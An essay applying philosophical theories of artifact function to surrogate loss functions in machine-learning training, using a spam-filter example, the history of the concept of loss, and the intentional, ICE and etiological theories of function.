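# What a loss function is for: theories of artifact function applied to machine-learning training

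## Loss functions, surrogates and the idea of an artifact's function

A loss function is a formula that scores the outputs of a machine-learning model, with a lower score for a better output. Training consists mostly of changing the model a little at a time so that this score falls. The designer seldom cares about the score itself. Someone who builds a spam filter wants few misfiled messages in next month's mail, but trains the filter by minimizing a different quantity that a computer can lower step by step. The quantity the designer wants the trained model to do well on is the *target*. A *surrogate loss* is a loss that the designer minimizes in place of the target because the target is hard to optimize directly.

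A surrogate's function could be to help reach the target, in which case a surrogate that no longer helps is failing. Or its function could be only to be minimized, in which case it cannot fail as long as its value goes down. Engineers can mostly get by without choosing between these views, but philosophers of technology and biology have spent decades on the same kind of question about can openers, bird wings and fertility charms. Their theories of function help structure this choice.

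### Training, step by step

The makers of a spam filter start by collecting messages and labeling each with the right answer y, which is +1 for spam and −1 for ordinary mail. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns a message into a score s. The filter treats the message as spam if s is positive and lets it through if s is negative.

Multiplying the label by the score gives the *margin*, m = y × s. The margin is positive when the answer is right and negative when it is wrong, and its size shows how far the score lies from the dividing line at zero. Many losses for two-way questions depend on the margin alone, including these:

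- The 0–1 loss is 1 for each wrong answer and 0 for each right one. (A margin of exactly zero counts as wrong here.)
- The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − m). It falls in a straight line as the margin grows and reaches zero at a margin of 1.
- The logistic loss is ln(1 + e^−m). It falls along a smooth curve and never quite reaches zero.

| Margin m | Answer | 0–1 loss | Hinge loss | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
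| −1 | wrong | 1 | 2 | 1.313 |
| 0 | counts as wrong | 1 | 1 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | right | 0 | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| 2 | right | 0 | 0 | 0.127 |

The average 0–1 loss over a set of messages is the share of wrong answers, which is close to what the filter's makers want to know. So why not train the filter to minimize this loss?

The trouble comes from how training lowers a loss, usually by *gradient descent*. For each weight, the computer calculates the slope of the loss, which is how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly and the others stayed the same. The list of these slopes is the gradient. The computer then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process, often many thousands of times.

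For example, a model might have a single weight w and compute the score s = w × x. It is trained on one example, with x = 2 and y = +1, and w starts at −0.25. The score is −0.5, so the answer is wrong and the 0–1 loss is 1. Raising w to −0.24 changes the score to −0.48, but the answer is still wrong and the loss is still 1. The slope is zero, so gradient descent never changes w and the model stays wrong. The hinge loss at the same starting point is 1.5, and it falls at a rate of 2 per unit increase in w. If each step is one-tenth of the slope, w rises to −0.05, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.55, while the hinge loss falls to 1.1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The answer becomes right at the second step.

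Adding more examples does not solve the problem. The average 0–1 loss over a thousand messages is constant except where some message's score crosses zero, and there it jumps by one-thousandth. Its slope is zero on the flat parts and undefined at the jumps. Holland and Tanabe (2023), in *A Survey of Learning Criteria Going Beyond the Usual Risk*, accordingly give the 0–1 loss as their example of an intractable loss, the kind for which people design surrogates.

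In the small example, the answer was already right before the last two steps, which only widened the margin. The arithmetic does not show whether widening the margin is part of the hinge loss's function or a by-product of using it.

### Risk, target and recipe

The filter's makers want it to work well on future mail. Statisticians call the expected loss on a fresh random case the *risk*. With the 0–1 loss, the risk is the probability of a wrong answer. The risk can't be computed exactly because the distribution of future messages is unknown, so training instead minimizes the average loss over the available examples. Textbooks call this empirical risk minimization. Holland and Tanabe set out the usual justification. If the examples are an independent random sample from the same distribution as the future cases, then under suitable conditions on the set of candidate models, and with enough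 examples, the model that does best on the sample will very probably have a risk close to the lowest among the candidates. This guarantee does not apply when future cases come from a different distribution.

A spam filter should make few errors on future mail. Training it on the hinge loss replaces future mail with a sample of old mail, and the number of errors with the hinge loss. Either substitute can fail while the other works. A filter may have a tiny hinge loss on old mail and a large one on new mail, or it may have a low hinge loss on new mail and still misfile more messages than a filter with a higher hinge loss.

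The error rate is not always the right target either. Holland and Tanabe mainly argue that the field has relied on averages out of convenience and habit, and that other properties of the losses across cases can matter more. One of their examples is class imbalance, where even the lowest possible error rate can come with very poor results on the rarer class. If one message in a hundred is spam, a filter that lets everything through is wrong 1% of the time and catches no spam. Its makers would reject it, which is good evidence that the plain error rate was never their target, even if they stated it as one.

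Researchers usually go back to error rates when they evaluate a trained model. *Loss* (Campolo 2025), a history of the idea of error in machine learning, quotes the opening of a well-known paper by Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues, whose neural network sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. On test images, the network's first guess was wrong 37.5% of the time, and the right class was missing from its first five guesses 17.0% of the time. Both figures are averages of a 0–1 loss. The team used them to report the network's performance but trained it with a many-class relative of the logistic loss.

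A *training recipe* is the loss together with the optimizer (the rule that turns slopes into changes of the weights), the data, the schedule (how large the steps are and how they change over time), the stopping rule, and the final evaluation. The recipe, unlike the hinge loss alone, specifies whether training stops when errors on fresh mail begin to climb.

### How "loss" became a training signal

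The word "loss" comes from the economics of mistakes. Campolo dates its arrival in statistics to 1939, with the mathematician Abraham Wald, who treated statistical inference as a kind of decision-making. Wald wrote that in many questions about industrial production, one can "express the importance of an error in terms of money". Scrapping a good batch of shells and shipping a bad one are both errors, but they don't cost the same, and merely counting errors ignores that difference.

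Wald apparently did not use "loss function" as a technical term. Holland and Tanabe report that he wrote "weight function" for the formula and "risk" for its expected value. MacTutor's *Abraham Wald*, a page in the history-of-mathematics archive at St Andrews, quotes an appraisal of the 1939 paper that credits him with defining "loss functions", but that looks like a later writer's vocabulary. Another appraisal on MacTutor uses "weight and risk functions". In *Note on an Article by Sir Ronald Fisher* (1956), the statistician Jerzy Neyman thought that the notion of a cost function for faulty judgments was due to Laplace, and after him to Gauss, which would put it more than a century before Wald.

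In Wald's scheme, the loss grades decisions by assigning a penalty to deciding one thing when the truth is another. The statistician looks for a procedure with low expected loss. The 0–1 loss works well for this purpose even though it has no useful slope, because comparing procedures by their average loss doesn't require one.

Campolo's history describes how error acquired a second use. For nineteenth-century astronomers, an error was the distance between a measurement and an unknown true value, which they hoped to approach by averaging many measurements. Machine learning starts from known pairs of inputs and outputs. Frank Rosenblatt, who introduced an early neural network called the perceptron in 1958, argued in a later report that researchers had to re-examine the concept of error. He took it to be the difference between the network's response and the one its trainer desired. He also sketched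 a way of sending corrections backwards through a network, from output to input. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made a version of this work for networks with intermediate layers, using the derivative of the error measure with respect to each weight. They could not prove that the method would find the best weights, but used simulations to argue that it did well in practice.

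Campolo describes the change in normative terms, as a shift from uncertainty about a true value to the pursuit of a desired one. The change also affected the choice of formula. Once people computed corrections from the error measure, it mattered how the measure changed with the model's output, as well as what values it took. The 0–1 loss is an excellent measure of error but useless for computing corrections, so people train with a surrogate.

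Vladimir Vapnik gave losses another role. He distinguished kinds of learning task by their loss functions: the 0–1 loss for recognizing patterns, squared error for regression (predicting a number), and the log loss for estimating a probability density. Campolo concludes that loss functions can serve to distinguish tasks as well as to update weights. This raises a problem for the spam filter, whichever loss defines its task. If the 0–1 loss defines pattern recognition, then a computer minimizing the hinge loss is, strictly, working on a different task, and only the hope that a low hinge loss brings few errors connects the two. If instead the loss actually used defines the task, the filter's makers are wrong about what they are training it to do.

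### Artifacts and what they are for

A theory of what loss functions are for has to start from what kind of thing they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* gives the definition that philosophers usually assume: an artifact is an object that someone makes intentionally for some purpose. The definition has three conditions. The making must be intentional, which excludes the shavings from a woodcarver's knife. It must modify some material, which excludes a stick you pick up and throw for the dog. And it must have a purpose, which excludes the scraps left when you tear up paper for no reason.

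A loss function that someone devises for training easily passes the first and third tests. The second is harder to apply because a formula has no material to modify. The encyclopedia's article allows for such cases, noting that philosophers have offered software, languages, belief systems and musical performances as artifacts, and a formula is no stranger a candidate than a language. The category also has unclear borders. In the article's example, someone carries a shell home from the beach and uses it as a paperweight, and it is unclear whether moving or washing the shell counts as modifying it. A designer who takes the logistic loss from a textbook is a little like the shell collector, except that people have already used the formula to train models, while the shell has no history of holding down paper.

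A theory of function has to correctly distinguish an artifact's function from its side effects. Whenever a laptop fan runs, it cools the processor and hums, but everyone would say that the fan is only for cooling. For the hinge loss, the theory has to determine whether the function is the falling error rate or the widening margins.

A theory of function must also allow for failure. A fan clogged with dust cools nothing, but it is still supposed to cool, which is why its owner cleans it or takes it back to the shop. Philosophers call a function that a thing keeps even when it fails to perform it a *proper function*, and they call the failure a *malfunction*. If a thing's function were whatever it currently does, malfunction would be impossible, and a surrogate loss whose minimization made the model worse would have the function of making models worse.

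Finally, a theory of function should help to explain why an artifact exists or is where it is. A laptop has a fan because fans cool, not because they hum. Similarly, a training recipe uses the hinge loss partly because the 0–1 loss is a step function, which gives gradient-based training no useful slope, and partly because people have found that hinge-trained classifiers make few errors. These reasons do not obviously point to the same function. The first suggests that the loss is there to supply slopes, and the second that it is there to keep errors rare.

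People often use artifacts for jobs other than their proper function, a complication that mostly doesn't arise for bodily organs. Examples in the encyclopedia's article include plates, whose proper function is to hold food, used as saucers under potted plants, and the heel of a shoe used to drive in a nail. A good theory will not count every such use as a proper function, and theories differ considerably in how easily they avoid doing so.

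There are three competing families of theory. Intentional theories hold that an artifact's function comes from the purposes of those who design, make or use it. Etiological theories (the word refers to causes) hold that a thing's function is the effect for which things of its kind were selected or copied. System theories hold that a thing's function is its contribution to a capacity of a larger system. Some philosophers combine elements of these, and the encyclopedia's article orders the accounts by how large a role human intentions play in each.

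No published work seems to apply any of these theories directly to a loss function. The nearest is Ferrario's *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), which sorts whole AI systems into kinds by the technical capability their designers intended, such as predicting individual credit-risk scores. Ferrario examines when a system remains the same system after retraining physically changes it, and does not treat the loss used in retraining as having a function of its own. Still, if a credit-scoring system is for predicting credit risk, that purpose is a natural place to look for the target that its loss stands in for. This leaves open whether the loss inherits the system's purpose or has a smaller one of its own.

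### What exactly has the function

The phrase "the hinge loss" is ambiguous, and theories of artifact function give silly answers if applied to the wrong thing. It can refer to the formula max(0, 1 − m), which exists, in whatever sense formulas exist, whether or not anyone trains a model with it. The same formula describes the payoff of a put option in finance, which lets its holder sell a share at a fixed price. If that price is 1 and the share's market price at expiry is m, the option pays max(0, 1 − m). The formula by itself is no more for classifying mail than for pricing options, so any function the hinge loss has must belong to something more specific.

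Three candidates remain. The first is the formula that somebody chose for a training recipe, such as the hinge loss for training classifiers, which many teams can use at once. The second is the code that computes it, which may exist in thousands of copies. The third is the formula's use in one particular training run. Philosophers would call the first a *type* and the third a *token*, like a coin design and an individual coin. Code can be either, because a program is a type and each copy of it on a disk is a token.

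It is hard to see how a type could be an artifact, because artifacts are made by someone at a particular time, while types, on a common view, are abstract and eternal, like numbers. Amie Thomasson proposed an intermediate category of *abstract artifacts*, which have no location in space and time but which people create and can destroy. She introduced it to make sense of fictional characters and thought it would help with literary and musical works too. Nurbay Irmak has applied it to software, the published case most similar to a loss function.

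The main objection is that if abstract things have no causes or effects, it is unclear how anyone could create one. For music, Jerrold Levinson answers that the composer selects a sound structure that already existed and *indicates* it by writing a score that tells performers what to play. Others hold that an abstract artifact depends for its existence on concrete things: an author's acts, a first instance, later copies, and people able to understand them. It begins when these begin and ends when the last of them is gone. Irmak has argued that this dependence lets a maker create the abstract thing without causing it in the ordinary sense. Julian Dodd instead accepts that composers discover their works rather than create them.

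Levinson's account fits loss functions better than it fits symphonies. It sounds odd to say that Beethoven merely picked out a pattern that was already available, but not that somebody picked out max(0, 1 − m) and proposed training classifiers with it. On the dependence view, the proposal would create something that could also go out of existence. If every paper, program and memory that connected the formula with training models disappeared, the training loss would no longer exist, and the formula would be in the same position as before anyone thought of it.

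We need not treat loss functions as abstract artifacts. Some philosophers of art argue that there are no repeatable works, only separate things that resemble each other or are copied from an original. According to the encyclopedia's article, this is more plausible for everyday goods than for music. On this view, individual quarters are just similar coins that the United States Mint produces by copying. The hinge loss would then be a family of similar pieces of code and uses that engineers copy from one another.

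In asking what a loss is for, choosing between these views matters less than distinguishing the things that might have the function. Suppose a programmer's slip makes one copy of the code return m − 1 instead of 1 − m. Training with that copy pushes the margins down and makes the filter worse. The code and the run have gone wrong, but the hinge loss as people choose it for recipes has not. Now suppose the code is correct and the filter still gets worse because the hinge loss was a poor choice for this mail. The code does what it should, and any fault lies in choosing this formula for this recipe. The formula as chosen is therefore the best first candidate for having a function related to the target, since designers select it, others copy it, and it can turn out to be the wrong choice.

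## Function as the designer's purpose

If the thing with a function is a formula that somebody chose for a training recipe, the obvious candidate for its function is that person's purpose in choosing it. The makers of the spam filter train on the hinge loss because they want few misfiled messages. On the *intentional theory*, that is what their hinge loss is for, just as a can opener is for opening cans because somebody made it to open them. Artiga's *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function* gives the simplest version, on which an object has a certain function exactly when someone designs, produces or uses it intending it to perform that function.

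### Believing or hoping

Karen Neander defended a well-known form of this view in 1991. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, she contrasted designers with natural selection. Wings got their function over a long history in which birds reproduced wings because of what wings did. A designer can foresee an effect and so needs no such history. For Neander, a designer who "believes or hopes" that an artifact will do a certain job, and selects it for that reason, gives it that function. A new hammer has its function before it hits anything, and someone who drives in a nail with the heel of her shoe immediately gives the heel that function.

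On this account, the first hinge loss anyone picked for training had a function before the first training run. It would have kept that function even if every run had gone badly, because a failed run doesn't change what the designer hoped for. The theory therefore allows for malfunction.

John Searle called functions *agentive* if they depend on people's purposes, as those of hearts and wings do not. Some agentive functions are *status functions*, which a thing has because people collectively accept that it does. Gold ingots and bitcoin can both serve as money although they have nothing physical in common. The hinge loss does not get its function this way, because agreement cannot make a loss supply corrections. If everyone in the field agreed to treat the 0–1 loss as a source of corrections, its slope would still be zero. The error rate on a standard test set is closer to money, since researchers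 could have settled on a different set, and the one they use is standard partly because they accept it.

On Lynne Rudder Baker's account, a stop sign must be made by someone who understands what stop signs are for, knows how to make one, intends to make one for that purpose, and more or less succeeds. A cosmic ray that happened to turn a piece of scrap metal red with white lettering would not have made a stop sign. The programmer discussed earlier, whose slip made a copy of the hinge loss return m − 1 instead of 1 − m, met the first three conditions. The programmer arguably failed the last, depending on how strictly one reads "more or less". If so, the faulty code does not count as even a defective hinge loss.

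Neander's condition that the designer *selects* the artifact raises the question of which reasons for selection determine its function, because people select a loss over particular alternatives, for different reasons in each case. The filter's makers prefer the hinge loss to the 0–1 loss because its slopes are usable. They might prefer it to the logistic loss because its slope is exactly zero for any message with a margin above 1, so training concentrates on the messages that the filter gets wrong or only just gets right. They want both features because they want few misfiled messages. The makers intend all of these effects, so the simple theory counts each one as a function. The hinge loss can then perform one function while failing at another, for example by supplying usable slopes to a filter that misfiles half the mail.

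Other people may choose the same formula for a different purpose. A researcher comparing the speed of two optimizers might train a filter on the hinge loss, record how quickly the loss falls, and delete the filter without trying it on new mail. For this researcher, the hinge loss is only there to be minimized. So the intentional theory doesn't settle whether surrogates in general are for reaching the target or only for being minimized. That depends on who chose the loss and why.

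### What people usually want from a surrogate

In the chapter *Optimization for Training Deep Models* of *Deep Learning* (2016), Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville write that machine learning "usually acts indirectly". Practitioners care about some performance measure P, defined on test cases, but they reduce a different cost function, J, "in the hope that doing so will improve P". In pure optimization, minimizing J is the goal itself.

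This is close to Neander's "believes or hopes", although the textbook is explaining how training differs from optimization and offers no theory of function. It is good evidence of what people who train models generally want, but it can't establish what a particular team wanted.

The chapter's description of *early stopping* is stronger evidence, because it concerns what people do. Practitioners typically keep some labeled examples out of training, use them to estimate the error rate on new cases, and stop training when that estimate begins to rise. The surrogate often still has steep slopes at this point, so more training would lower it. Stopping then makes sense if the practitioner wants few errors and is using the surrogate to achieve that, but not if the goal is the lowest possible surrogate.

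Goodfellow and colleagues also give reasons for the hope. Exactly minimizing the expected 0–1 loss is typically intractable, even for a linear classifier, because the computation required grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Their example of a surrogate is the negative log-likelihood, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. With two classes, this is the logistic loss. A margin of 0 corresponds to a probability of one half, and −ln(1/2) is 0.693, the value in the earlier table. A model that does well on this loss gives good estimates of each class's probability, and choosing the most probable class each time then gives the fewest errors on average.

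On the intentional theory, whether widening the margins is part of a loss's function depends on what the designer intended. Goodfellow and colleagues explain in the same chapter that with the log-likelihood as surrogate, the test error rate often keeps falling long after the training error rate has reached zero, because training continues to push the classes apart, which makes the classifier more reliable. A designer who chooses the logistic loss for this reason intends the wider margins as a means to fewer errors, so widening them is part of the loss's function. For a designer who has never heard of the effect, the wider margins are a by-product, even though the formula and the arithmetic are the same.

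### Passing uses

The simple theory requires so little to give a new artifact a function that it also makes it easy to give new functions to old ones. Suppose an engineer sorts the training mail by hinge loss and checks the messages with the highest values for wrong labels. If the filter gives a message a score of 3 but its label says ordinary mail, the margin is −3 and the hinge loss is 4, so the message will be near the top of the list. On the simple theory, finding labeling mistakes is now a function of the hinge loss, just as much as training filters is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a general difficulty for intentional theories. If intentions alone establish functions, proper and passing uses can differ only if the intentions differ.

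Some philosophers have responded by adding conditions. Artiga imagines someone in a living room deciding that the Eiffel Tower's function is to be a huge bird nest. To rule this out, Artiga counts an intention only if the person has some control over the object, which can mean making it, changing it, moving it, or purposely leaving it alone. De Ridder (2006), in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*, considers a mad designer who tries to build a spacecraft out of matchsticks. Nothing made of matchsticks could be a spacecraft, whatever the designer intended. De Ridder argues that we are justified in saying that something has a function only if we have evidence that normal examples of it can do the job.

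Both conditions are reasonable, but the engineer looking for labeling mistakes satisfies them. The engineer controls the calculation and can show us the mislabeled messages it turned up. The difference between this use and the usual one seems to be social. Textbooks and code libraries pass on the hinge loss as a way to train classifiers, but in this example only one engineer uses it to check labels. An intentional theory that appeals to this difference has to draw on more than one person's intention.

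### Effects nobody intended

A totem pole can strengthen a group's sense of identity even if no member of the group meant it to. The sociologist Robert Merton called such effects latent functions. Artiga cites them as a problem for purely intentional theories because they are functions that nobody gave the object.

A defender of the intentional theory can reply that an effect becomes a function only once people notice it and start choosing the artifact because of it. This could have happened with the benefit of pushing classes apart. Even if that benefit was a lucky by-product for the first people who trained on a smooth surrogate, a reader of Goodfellow and colleagues might now choose a smooth surrogate because of it.

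The reply is more convincing for loss functions than for totem poles, because engineers often investigate what their losses do and publish what they find. It doesn't help when people keep copying a loss because of one effect but all give some other reason for using it. That is a point in favor of theories based on copying.

### Several makers

If a loss's function comes from its designer's purpose, we have to decide who the designer is, because several people with different purposes can be involved. A researcher proposes the loss in a paper, hoping for wide margins. A programmer adds it to a code library and wants a fast routine that returns the correct value. A laboratory uses the routine in a training recipe because it wants a low error rate on a standard test. Finally, someone who needs a spam filter runs the recipe with its default settings, perhaps without knowing that there is a choice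 of loss.

In *Technical Functions*, Houkes and Vermaas (2010) see a basic problem for intentional theories in specifying which people determine an artifact's function, and which of their many intentions, wishes and beliefs do so.

Part of the disagreement disappears once we separate the formula from the code. The programmer's purpose for the code doesn't conflict with the researcher's or the laboratory's purpose for the formula chosen for training.

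On Artiga's account, the intentions of designers, producers and users can all help determine an artifact's function. In the clearest cases they intend roughly the same use, and cases where they differ are less central. Artiga's example of a mismatch is the Post-it note, whose inventor, Spencer Silver, had been trying to make a very strong adhesive. What users wanted from the notes matters much more to their present function.

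Houkes and Vermaas deal with the same problem by broadening the idea of a designer. They say Alexander Graham Bell developed the telephone to help people who were hard of hearing. They count him as a designer, along with the engineers who later adapted it for general communication and the customers who first used a telephone to listen in on their sleeping children. Similarly, a laboratory that works out how to use an existing loss on a new kind of problem would be one of that loss's designers, even if it didn't change the formula.

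Not all of a designer's intentions determine an artifact's function. Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, note that a company may produce cell phones to increase its market share. We shouldn't classify the phones as "market-share-enlargers", along with cars and laptops that other companies produced for the same reason. A laboratory might likewise choose a loss because a reviewer likes it or because it will give a publishable result, but we wouldn't say that the loss is for pleasing reviewers. To separate the relevant purposes from the others, Houkes and Vermaas look at how people plan to use the artifact.

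### The ICE theory

In their 2010 book, Houkes and Vermaas set four requirements for a theory of artifact function. It should separate proper functions from passing ones, allow for malfunction, and give new inventions the right functions. It should also require some support for the claim that an artifact has a function, even if the artifact is broken or has the function only briefly. Neander's account does well on new inventions, but a designer's hope is weak support for a claim about function.

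Houkes and Vermaas's own theory starts from the *use plan*, a series of considered actions, including the handling of objects, that a person takes to reach a goal. To make coffee, you put water in the pot, put grounds in a filter, and so on. This is a use plan for the pot and the grounds. They hold that designing is mainly working out a use plan and communicating it to others, and that inventing a new object to use in the plan is optional.

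Functions come second. The ICE theory takes its name from intention, causal role and evolution, the three older approaches from which it borrows, and it sets out when a person is justified in ascribing a function to something. In the 2009 version, a person is justified in ascribing a capacity to an item as its function, relative to a use plan and an *account* (the person's grounds for belief), if three conditions hold:

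- **I.** The person believes that the item has the capacity, and that the plan reaches its goals partly because of this capacity.
- **C.** The person can justify both beliefs on the basis of the account.
- **E.** The person has communicated the plan to others and testified to these beliefs, or else has received the plan along with testimony that its designer holds these beliefs.

De Ridder quotes an earlier version, from 2004, with a different clause E. It requires that the people who developed the plan intentionally selected the item for its capacity and intentionally communicated the plan. The later clause omits selection, but Houkes and Vermaas still describe designers as people who have selected objects to play a role in a plan. They use this history of selection to explain why a car is for transporting people and not for making noise, since it does both but its designers selected it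 only for transport.

De Ridder gives examples of what the account in clause C can be: what a new user has heard or read on the packaging, what a technically minded owner has learned by taking things apart, or what an engineer knows from science and from testing prototypes.

### A training recipe as a use plan

Houkes and Vermaas designed their theory for material objects. Their 2010 book sets aside theories and models, at least at first, and the capacities in clause I are physical and chemical. A formula instead has mathematical properties that can play the same part. For example, the hinge loss has a downward slope at every margin below 1. Beliefs, plans and testimony, which are central to the ICE theory, apply to loss functions as they do to material objects. This extension goes beyond what Houkes and Vermaas claim, but it lets us match each part of their theory to the spam filter.

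| Part of the theory | Spam filter trained on the hinge loss |
|---|---|
| Use plan | The recipe: collect labeled mail, lower the hinge loss by gradient descent, stop when errors on held-out mail begin to climb, then test on fresh mail |
| Goal | Few misfiled messages next month |
| Capacity | When training lowers the loss, wrong answers become rare |
| Clause I | The makers believe this and believe that the recipe works partly because of it |
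| Clause C | A mathematical result or a record of trials supports both beliefs |
| Clause E | A paper, manual or colleague passes on the recipe and the reasons for it |

A mathematical result supports the makers' belief. A wrong answer has a margin of zero or less, so its hinge loss is at least 1, and the hinge loss of a right answer is never negative. The average hinge loss is therefore at least the share of wrong answers. If the average across 1,000 messages is 0.04, the filter got at most 40 of them wrong.

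If the average hinge loss is 0.8, this argument lets the makers conclude only that there are no more than 800 errors, which is a weak bound. The argument also applies only to the messages on which they measured the loss. To extend it to next month's mail, they need Holland and Tanabe's sampling argument, which may fail if spammers change their wording.

The makers could instead rely on trials, for example if several earlier filters trained on the hinge loss made few errors on fresh mail. These results would support the whole recipe, including the data and the stopping rule, but wouldn't show how much the loss contributed. Clause I requires the makers to believe that the plan succeeds *partly because of* the loss's capacity. To justify this belief, they need trials that compare the hinge loss with another loss while keeping the rest of the recipe the same.

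The loss is one component of the recipe, and the person who uses the filter never handles it. *The physical connection* (2006) concludes that, for the components of artifacts, the ICE theory can accommodate engineers' habit of thinking that things have functions because of their physical structure. If the same holds for formulas, an engineer who says that the hinge loss is for supplying slopes, without mentioning any plan, need not be disagreeing with Houkes and Vermaas.

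The theory better explains the case of the engineer who used the hinge loss to find labeling mistakes. That use is a second use plan, and relative to it the loss can have the function of finding mistakes. Houkes and Vermaas discuss aspirin in the same way. It is a painkiller under a use plan of occasional high doses, and a blood thinner under a plan of lower daily doses to prevent cardiovascular problems.

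The *proper* use of an artifact, in their view, is to carry out a plan that has become socially established, typically because recognized designers worked it out and passed it on. Training classifiers is a proper use of the hinge loss because that use is established in textbooks and software libraries. Using the loss to check labels would become a proper use too if enough people came to rely on it.

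De Ridder emphasizes that people have legal rights regarding what an ordinary product ought to do in its established use, and that designers who violate those rights face sanctions. If my car won't start, I am entitled to say that it ought to, because competent engineers designed it to provide transport. I can't make the same complaint if the sound of the engine no longer sends a child to sleep, even if it always did before. The hinge loss has no comparable guarantee that would give recourse to someone who trains a bad filter with it, so "ought to" has less force for losses than for cars.

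It is also hard to decide when two plans are the same. Houkes and Vermaas ask whether dipping a tea bag in a cup and leaving it to stand in a pot are different plans, and if so, whether the tea bags are different artifacts. They accept that there may be no precise answer. Training recipes have the same problem, since teams often adjust step sizes and stopping rules. It is implausible that every adjustment gives the hinge loss a new function, but switching from stopping early to training until the loss is as low as possible might be enough to change the plan.

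### A loss with no justification

Suppose a researcher invents a loss on a hunch, hoping that it will reduce errors. There is no theorem about it and nobody has tried it. On Neander's theory, it already has the function of reducing errors. On the ICE theory, the researcher isn't yet justified in ascribing that function to it, because clause C fails. The first good set of trials could provide that justification.

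Few hunches are completely unsupported. A researcher who can show that the new loss always slopes toward right answers has some reason to expect it to help, unlike the designer of the matchstick spacecraft. The ICE theory doesn't specify how much support is enough. According to De Ridder, the account has to meet the normal standards for justifying beliefs. A formula with sensible slopes would probably meet them for the claim that the loss supplies corrections, but not for the claim that it reduces errors on new mail.

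Someone who accepts a library's default loss has no theorem or trials either, but may still satisfy clause C. De Ridder argues that people who aren't designers can take the designer's word for what an artifact is for, provided that designers are generally competent. If the manual recommends the hinge loss for sorting things into two classes, that recommendation can be enough to satisfy the clause. But the user must have some belief about the loss. A person who presses "train" without knowing that there is a loss hasn't ascribed any function to it.

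The designer's assurance also covers only the plan that the designer had in mind. Suppose the manual's author tested the default on problems where both classes were about equally common. If only one message in a hundred is spam, the manual gives the user much less reason to expect the default to work.

Everyone who uses a loss may also be relying on someone else to have checked it. Suppose a laboratory uses a loss because a well-known recipe does, the recipe's author took it from a library, and the library's author liked the look of the formula. On the ICE theory, the library's author wasn't justified in ascribing a function to the loss. The recipe's author and the laboratory may be, since it is usually reasonable to trust a widely used library. They would then be justified in a belief that nobody originally had a good reason to hold. This is an odd result, though testimony has the same weakness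 outside engineering. It also suggests that wide use alone is little evidence that anyone has checked that a loss works.

De Ridder also found a problem with clause I when a thing has failed and its owner knows it. If a practical joker removes the microphone from my telephone, clause I still allows me to say that the telephone is for talking to people, as long as I haven't noticed. Once I find out, I no longer believe that it has the capacity to transmit my voice, so the clause implies that I must stop ascribing the function to it, which seems wrong. De Ridder proposes that it should be enough for me to believe that the telephone *should* have the capacity, either because it would have worked without the interference or because of what its designers communicated.

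The same change would let the filter's makers say that their hinge loss is for reducing errors even after they find that it doesn't reduce them on their mail. But they would need a reason to say that it should. If a bug scrambled the labels, they can argue that the loss would have worked without the bug. If the labels are fine and nobody ever claimed that the hinge loss would work on mail like theirs, it is hard to see what reason they could give.

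## Function as the effect for which a thing is copied

The intentional theory has trouble with losses that people keep using because of one effect while giving some other reason. On the *etiological theory*, a thing's function is the effect that led people, or natural selection, to keep reproducing things of its kind. Nobody has to have intended that effect, but earlier things of the kind must actually have had it.

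### From Wright's formula to Millikan's histories

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z when two things are true:

- X is there because it does Z.
- Z is a result of X's being there.

Wright gives the example of a belt buckle that happens to stop a bullet. The bullet is stopped because the buckle is there, but the buckle isn't there because it stops bullets. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, describes much of the literature from the twenty years after Wright as refinement of his idea, including work by philosophers who resisted that description.

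Christopher Boorse gave a counterexample to Wright's formula. A scientist notices a leak in a hose carrying poisonous gas, but the gas knocks the scientist out before anyone can mend it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, and the release of gas is a result of the leak, so Wright's two conditions seem to hold. Yet nobody would say that the leak is *for* releasing gas.

*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) rules out such cases by requiring copying. Roughly, a thing has F as a *direct proper function* if it is a copy of earlier things that did F partly because of the features it copies, and if it exists because they did F. The leak isn't a copy of earlier leaks, so it has no such function.

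Millikan denies that her theory overlaps at all with Wright's, though many readers took it for a version of his. Wright held that X might be there now because X's do Z *now*, and refused to reduce this to what earlier X's had done. Millikan objects that Wright never explained how one fact about the present could cause another. In her theory, the "because" is an ordinary historical one.

This makes malfunction easy to explain. A defective can opener may not open cans, but that is still its function because it is a copy of openers that did. Most things of a kind may even fail to perform their function. Millikan points out that the typical mating display might not attract a mate. Similarly, a loss could have the function of keeping errors rare even if most training runs that used it produced bad classifiers, as long as people copied it because of the runs that produced good ones.

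A piece of driftwood shaped exactly like an oar is not an oar, however, because it was not copied from one. Millikan accepts the much stranger consequence that if an accident assembled a molecule-for-molecule double of you, its heart would not have the function of pumping blood, because the double would have no ancestors. The history of copying also matters for *cross-entropy*, the standard loss for classifiers and language models, which scores a prediction by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. In 1952 the statistician I. J. Good proposed the same kind of score for grading forecasters. The formula has separate histories of copying in forecasting and in network training, so it can have a different function in each.

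### The chameleon and the untried loss

A theory based on copying has trouble explaining how new things can have functions. Millikan addresses this with *derived* proper functions, and the standard example is a chameleon. Suppose a chameleon sits on an unusual brown surface and its skin turns a shade that no chameleon's skin has ever been. The new shade has no history of hiding chameleons, but it gets its function from the mechanism that changes the skin color, which does have that history.

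Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* explains that the direct function of an animal's color-changing mechanism is relational. The mechanism is supposed to produce a color that matches whatever the animal is sitting on. Once the animal sits on a particular brown surface, the mechanism is supposed to produce that brown. The skin color then inherits the functions that the mechanism is supposed to perform by means of it, such as hiding the animal, but not the mechanism's unrelated functions.

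According to Millikan, human intentions work in much the same way. Their evolved function is to bring about whatever they are intentions to do. A researcher who invents a loss to reduce misfiled mail therefore gives it the derived function of reducing misfiled mail, before anyone has copied it and even if it doesn't work. So far this agrees with Neander's verdict. The difference comes when others take up the loss and it acquires a direct function as well, which depends on what earlier uses of it achieved. The two usually coincide, but they need not. (Whether a loss that a search program writes could also have a derived function is a separate matter.)

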